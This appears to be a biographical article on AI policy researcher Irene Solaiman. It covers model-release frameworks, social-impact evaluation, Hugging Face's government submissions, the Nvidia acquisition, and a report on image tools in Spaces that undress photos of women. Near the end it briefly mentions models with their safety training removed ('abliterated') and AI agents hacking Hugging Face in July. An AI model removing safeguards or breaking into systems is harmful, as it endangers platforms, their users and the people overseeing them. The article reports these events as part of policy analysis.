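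This shows that closed models can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that open ones are as easy to control. A company can block a user or switch off fine-tuning on its own servers, but it can't do either on a copy running on someone else's computer. The authors accepted that nobody can monitor such copies. Cost is not a lasting barrier either. They noted that small versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, could already run on a personal computer.

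More recent proposals match the form of release to the danger. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers would publish full weights only if the risk stayed broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. For models of intermediate risk, they would use staged release, downloads for approved users, or an API while they evaluated whether to release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favours tiers, with specific safety tests determining what a developer may release. The intermediate options are much the same as those Solaiman described in 2023, and weights downloaded by approved users could still leak.

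### A framework for social impact

Decisions about releasing a system depend on knowing how it affects people. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) proposes what evaluators should examine. Solaiman and Zeerak Talat, then at the Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, contributed equally. The other 29 authors included her Hugging Face colleagues Jernite, Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni and Avijit Ghosh. Solaiman contributed to 18 of the 19 sections on particular impacts, and was the only contributor to the one on widening gaps in resources.

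The framework began with workshops for thirty experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. Thirty more researchers joined at a conference in 2023, and a year of literature reviews followed.

The authors distinguished what evaluators can measure in a "base system", before anyone has chosen a use for it, from what appears only when people use it. For example, evaluators can test in a laboratory whether a model associates a nationality with crime. But whether that association keeps anyone from getting a job depends on whether and how an employer uses the model to screen applicants.

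| In the base system | In society |
|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Trustworthiness and autonomy |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Inequality, marginalisation and violence |
| Disparate performance (working worse for some groups) | Concentration of authority |
| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | Labour and creativity |
| Privacy and data protection | Ecosystem and environment |
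| Financial costs | |
| Data and content moderation labour | |

The rows are not pairs, though the authors linked each category on the left to at least one on the right.

Environmental impact shows why they wanted both kinds of evaluation. For a base system, developers can use tools such as CodeCarbon to record their processors' electricity use. To convert this into carbon emissions, they also need to know how the local grid generates its power. A hypothetical training run that used 1,000 megawatt-hours would produce 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 500 tonnes on one that emits 500 grams. These figures omit the emissions from manufacturing the hardware and running the finished model. The authors found no agreement on what a complete footprint should include.

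At the level of society, evaluators also need to ask who is harmed. Mining, emissions and data centres' water use disproportionately affect poorer countries, mostly in the southern hemisphere and the tropics. Measuring a single training run cannot reveal this. The paper suggested borrowing the accounting categories that companies use for greenhouse gases, which include indirect emissions outside a company's control. Its proposed remedies ranged from energy-efficiency leaderboards to caps on consumption.

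The framework identifies what to evaluate but sets no threshold for an acceptable result. The authors recommended giving all the categories equal importance, which is little help to a developer who can run only some of the tests. They also warned that evaluations cannot justify using AI to violate people's rights.

### The EvalEval Coalition and what developers report

The social impact framework led to a continuing group, the EvalEval Coalition, whose name is short for "evaluating evaluations". Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition. EvalEval dates its current work to a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, and has working groups for research, infrastructure and organisation.

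The coalition then used the seven base-system categories to check what developers publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), led by Anka Reuel, Ghosh and Jenny Chim, examined 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. It also drew on interviews with ten people at organisations that develop models. Solaiman was one of six advisers, along with Talat, Jernite and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, so she had a smaller part in it than in the framework.

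The researchers scored each source in each category, giving 0 for not mentioning an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results without enough detail about the method, and 3 for a full account. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference in diligence. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each category, so those studies were likely to cover it in detail. They included a developer's report because it accompanied a model, and it could score zero on a category it didn't mention. The scores also measure how much a source disclosed, not how good its tests were.

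Developers' low scores are still informative, especially on subjects that outsiders cannot investigate alone. Only 15 of the 186 developReports, about 8%, mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models released three years later, so developers had evidently been able to report these costs earlier. One interviewee said that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center", which makes emissions hard to calculate. Another said that companies often run evaluations only when they help sell a product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator.

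Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily. It dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovered to 1.09 in the third.

Hugging Face, Solaiman's employer, ranked thirteenth among the 16 developers in the study's main comparison, with an average score of 0.43 for reports on its own models. It scored zero on disparate performance, privacy, and data and moderation labour. Google came first with 1.30, while OpenAI scored 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. The researchers disclosed that some of them had worked on models in the sample.

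Reuel and colleagues recommended standard reporting templates, as well as legal protection for developers who disclose problems in good faith. In February 2026, the coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a common format and shared collection for evaluation results, with Solaiman as one of eleven authors. According to EvalEval, evaluators can send a record to Hugging Face, and the score then appears on the model's page with a link to the full details. This should make existing results easier to find and compare, but developers would still have to volunteer facts only they know, such as what they paid their data workers.

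## Policy work at Hugging Face and public recognition (2022 to 2026)

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets for others to download. It also hosts Spaces, small applications that let visitors use a model in a web browser. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and 18 million users.

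Other people made most of the models and datasets that Hugging Face hosts, so rules about AI models affect the company even when it had no part in training them. It would have less to host if a government required a licence to publish model weights, and a law making hosts answerable for what users upload would force it to check millions of files. Copyright law also affects the company because datasets can contain protected works.

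### Titles and duties

Solaiman joined Hugging Face as policy director in April 2022 and probably became head of global policy between March and November 2023. She was still listed as policy director in March 2023. The earliest dated use of the newer title is in Hugging Face's list of its policy materials, in the entry for her evidence to the House of Lords in November 2023. However, a copy of her Wikipedia article labelled March 2026 dates the title to 2022.

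The evidence for her current title is weaker. The Wikipedia copy lists her as chief policy officer since 2025, but no known Hugging Face page confirms it. No known source places her in the post after March 2026.

In late 2023, SCAI's conference page described her job as leading public policy and researching social impact. According to the introduction to Hugging Face's list of policy materials, no single department does the company's policy work. Researchers, lawyers and engineers all contribute, and the work sits outside any communications or "global affairs" division. Her Hugging Face profile includes an article with the same title as that introduction, "Public Policy at Hugging Face", and a dataset of the company's policy materials, so she seems to have kept the record of this work as well as leading it.

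### What Hugging Face told governments

The company's list has 36 entries from June 2022 to March 2026. Twenty-two concern the United States, ten the European Union and its member states, and four the United Kingdom. Most respond to public consultations, in which a government agency invites anyone to answer its questions. The subjects range from copyright and data protection to the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

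Only four entries name the person who spoke or wrote. Two are from Clément Delangue, the chief executive, who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives and gave a statement to a Senate forum, both in 2023. Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, gave a statement to another Senate forum. Solaiman gave oral evidence to the House of Lords, two months after Hugging Face had answered the UK Parliament's written questions about large language models. The other 32 entries are statements by the company. Solaiman probably worked on many of them, given her job, but the list does not show which arguments were hers.

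Her profile includes the articles in which Hugging Face presented two of its early pieces of policy advice. The first, in June 2022, two months after Solaiman arrived, supported the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers computing power and data that only large companies could otherwise afford. Hugging Face asked the government to appoint advisers with both technical and ethical expertise, set standards for documenting models and datasets, and provide tools that people could use without programming. It also wanted the programme to watch for models with a high potential for misuse. The advice has much in common with her research. The GPT-2 report had covered documentation and misuse, and *Beyond Release* later treated ease of use as a part of access.

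The second article presents the company's June 2023 response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy. The NTIA had asked how audits, assessments and similar chects could make AI systems accountable. Hugging Face replied that accountability depends on documentation and transparency, since outsiders cannot assess a system without knowing what went into it. It also argued that no single organisation has the expertise to judge these systems, so the people they affect should take part. Hugging Face hosts open models and would benefit from such rules, because open developers already publish much of what the rules would require. But the low disclosure scores that Reuel and colleagues later found support its argument for transparency.

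By March 2025, the Trump administration was preparing an AI Action Plan, intended chiefly to keep the United States ahead in AI, and had asked for proposals. Hugging Face recommended that the government treat open-source software and open science as foundations of American success in AI. It also favoured smaller, more efficient models, which more organisations can afford to run, and argued that open systems improve security because users can inspect them. The company had also supported openness in 2023, but now presented it mainly as a source of economic strength.

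The company's influence on the results is hard to establish. In March 2024, it responded to another NTIA consultation, on whether the government should restrict models whose weights are widely available. That July, the NTIA recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting such models for the time being. Hugging Face wanted this outcome, but so did many of the other companies, researchers and campaign groups that sent comments.

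### The company's interest in openness

Hugging Face earns money from a platform that depends on other people publishing their models, so it has a financial interest in the advice it gives governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. At that price, the buyer is paying mostly for the platform's future growth, and strict limits on open models would make the platform worth less.

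Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, so a commercial motive does not show which side is right. Solaiman's research is less one-sided than the company's advocacy. Her release gradient recommends no single level of openness, and she advised on the study in which Hugging Face scored low for its reporting on social impact. Still, she studies how open AI systems should be while representing a company that needs many of them to be open.

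### Sexual images made without consent

In July 2026, the European watchdog AI Forensics published an investigation of Hugging Face's Spaces. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of nine leading image tools would undress a picture of a woman given a plain request. WIRED also covered the findings, and on 30 July Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue about them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

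Hassan's letter gives more figures. The request that undressed the woman was six words long. In a separate review of almost 500 Spaces, the researchers found signs that 3% checked the images they produced, and none checked users' requests or uploaded pictures. AI Forensics then set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, to see what people would ask for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual. More than 80% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

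The requests came from visitors to a few experimental Spaces, so they may not reflect how people use the whole platform. The tests of existing tools don't have that weakness because they measured what the tools would do when asked. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors, so the failure was in enforcement.

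According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged to WIRED a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform would not be technically possible. This claim has some merit, since other people write the code that runs in Spaces and one filter could not easily cover every program. But a company could examine the most popular image editors individually, and AI Forensics found the problem in seven of the nine it tried.

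The case also differs from the usual argument about open weights because a Space runs on a site that Hugging Face controls, so the company can remove it, unlike a downloaded model. Responsibility for safeguards is harder to assign, because one party may have trained the model, another may have built the application and a third may host it. Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August what each party does to prevent misuse, how many offending tools the company had found and how many it had removed.

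Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

In the autumn, critics focused on downloadable models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safety training. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. A label does not show that a model is good at hacking, and security researchers have legitimate uses for models that do not refuse requests. AI agents had also hacked Hugging Face in July, in an incident that involved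 OpenAI models.

### The agreement with Nvidia

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to shares for employees who stay. Delangue said that Nvidia's change of leadership in November, when Huang left and was then reinstated, had not stopped the plan.

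Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that its users would not need Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department has been asking how the deal would affect competition, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would gain control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the platform to harm rivals.

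If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, whoever leads policy there will speak for part of a much larger company with its own interests. Nvidia sells the processors that run models, so it gains when more organisations run their own copies. By Huang's account, it is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Both companies therefore have an interest in open weights, but their interests could diverge on other subjects that Hugging Face has raised with governments, such as efficient models that need fewer processors.

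### The MIT Technology Review award

MIT Technology Review named Solaiman one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 in 2023, in the artificial intelligence and robotics category. The magazine cited her work on GPT-2's release and her continuing efforts to develop clear, standard processes for releasing models. She told the magazine she wanted generative AI to work well for "people who aren't interfacing with generative AI systems" but would probably be affected by them anyway.

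The magazine also made a claim about her influence, stating that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were using her phased approach for ChatGPT, the new Bing search engine and LLaMA. The three releases were quite different from one another:

| System | First release | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022, as a free "research preview" for anyone in a supported country who opened an account | A paid version in February 2023 and an API in March |
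| New Bing (Microsoft) | February 2023, as a preview with a waiting list | Open to everyone with a Microsoft account in May |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023, in four sizes at once, with weights for approved researchers | Someone leaked the weights within about a week |

Bing fits the description best. Microsoft admitted people gradually and changed the system as it learned how they used it. Ten days after the launch, for example, it limited conversations to five turns because the chatbot had behaved strangely in long ones. But Microsoft hosted Bing and could alter or withdraw it at any time, whereas each step of GPT-2's release was irreversible.

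Meta released LLaMA's weights, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but it restricted who could have them instead of holding back the larger sizes while it studied the smaller ones. On Solaiman's scale, this was a gated download. The leak left Meta little time to learn from the period of restricted access.

ChatGPT is the weakest example of staged release, since the public could use it from the first day. But OpenAI described it as a step in the "iterative deployment" of its systems and had offered related models through its API for more than two years. In that broader sense, the company was still releasing its systems in stages, although it never offered ChatGPT's weights for download.

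All three companies therefore limited access in some way, but only Microsoft clearly released its system in phases. The magazine gives no evidence that any of them got the idea from Solaiman. OpenAI is the most likely to have done so, since it had employed her and published the GPT-2 report. A simpler explanation for the other two is that software companies have long used previews and waiting lists. Gmail, for instance, was invitation-only when it launched in 2004.

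### Advisory roles

By December 2023, Solaiman also held several outside positions, according to her SCAI biography. She sat on the policy steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and campaign groups. She was on the advisory committee of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. She mentored students in technology ethics and policy at Stanford and held a fellowship from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

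According to the same biography, she advised on responsible AI at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and at the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards. Her FWD50 biography lists both roles under her earlier title of policy director, so they probably began before she became head of global policy. Neither biography names the projects she advised on, and it is unclear which of these positions she still holds.
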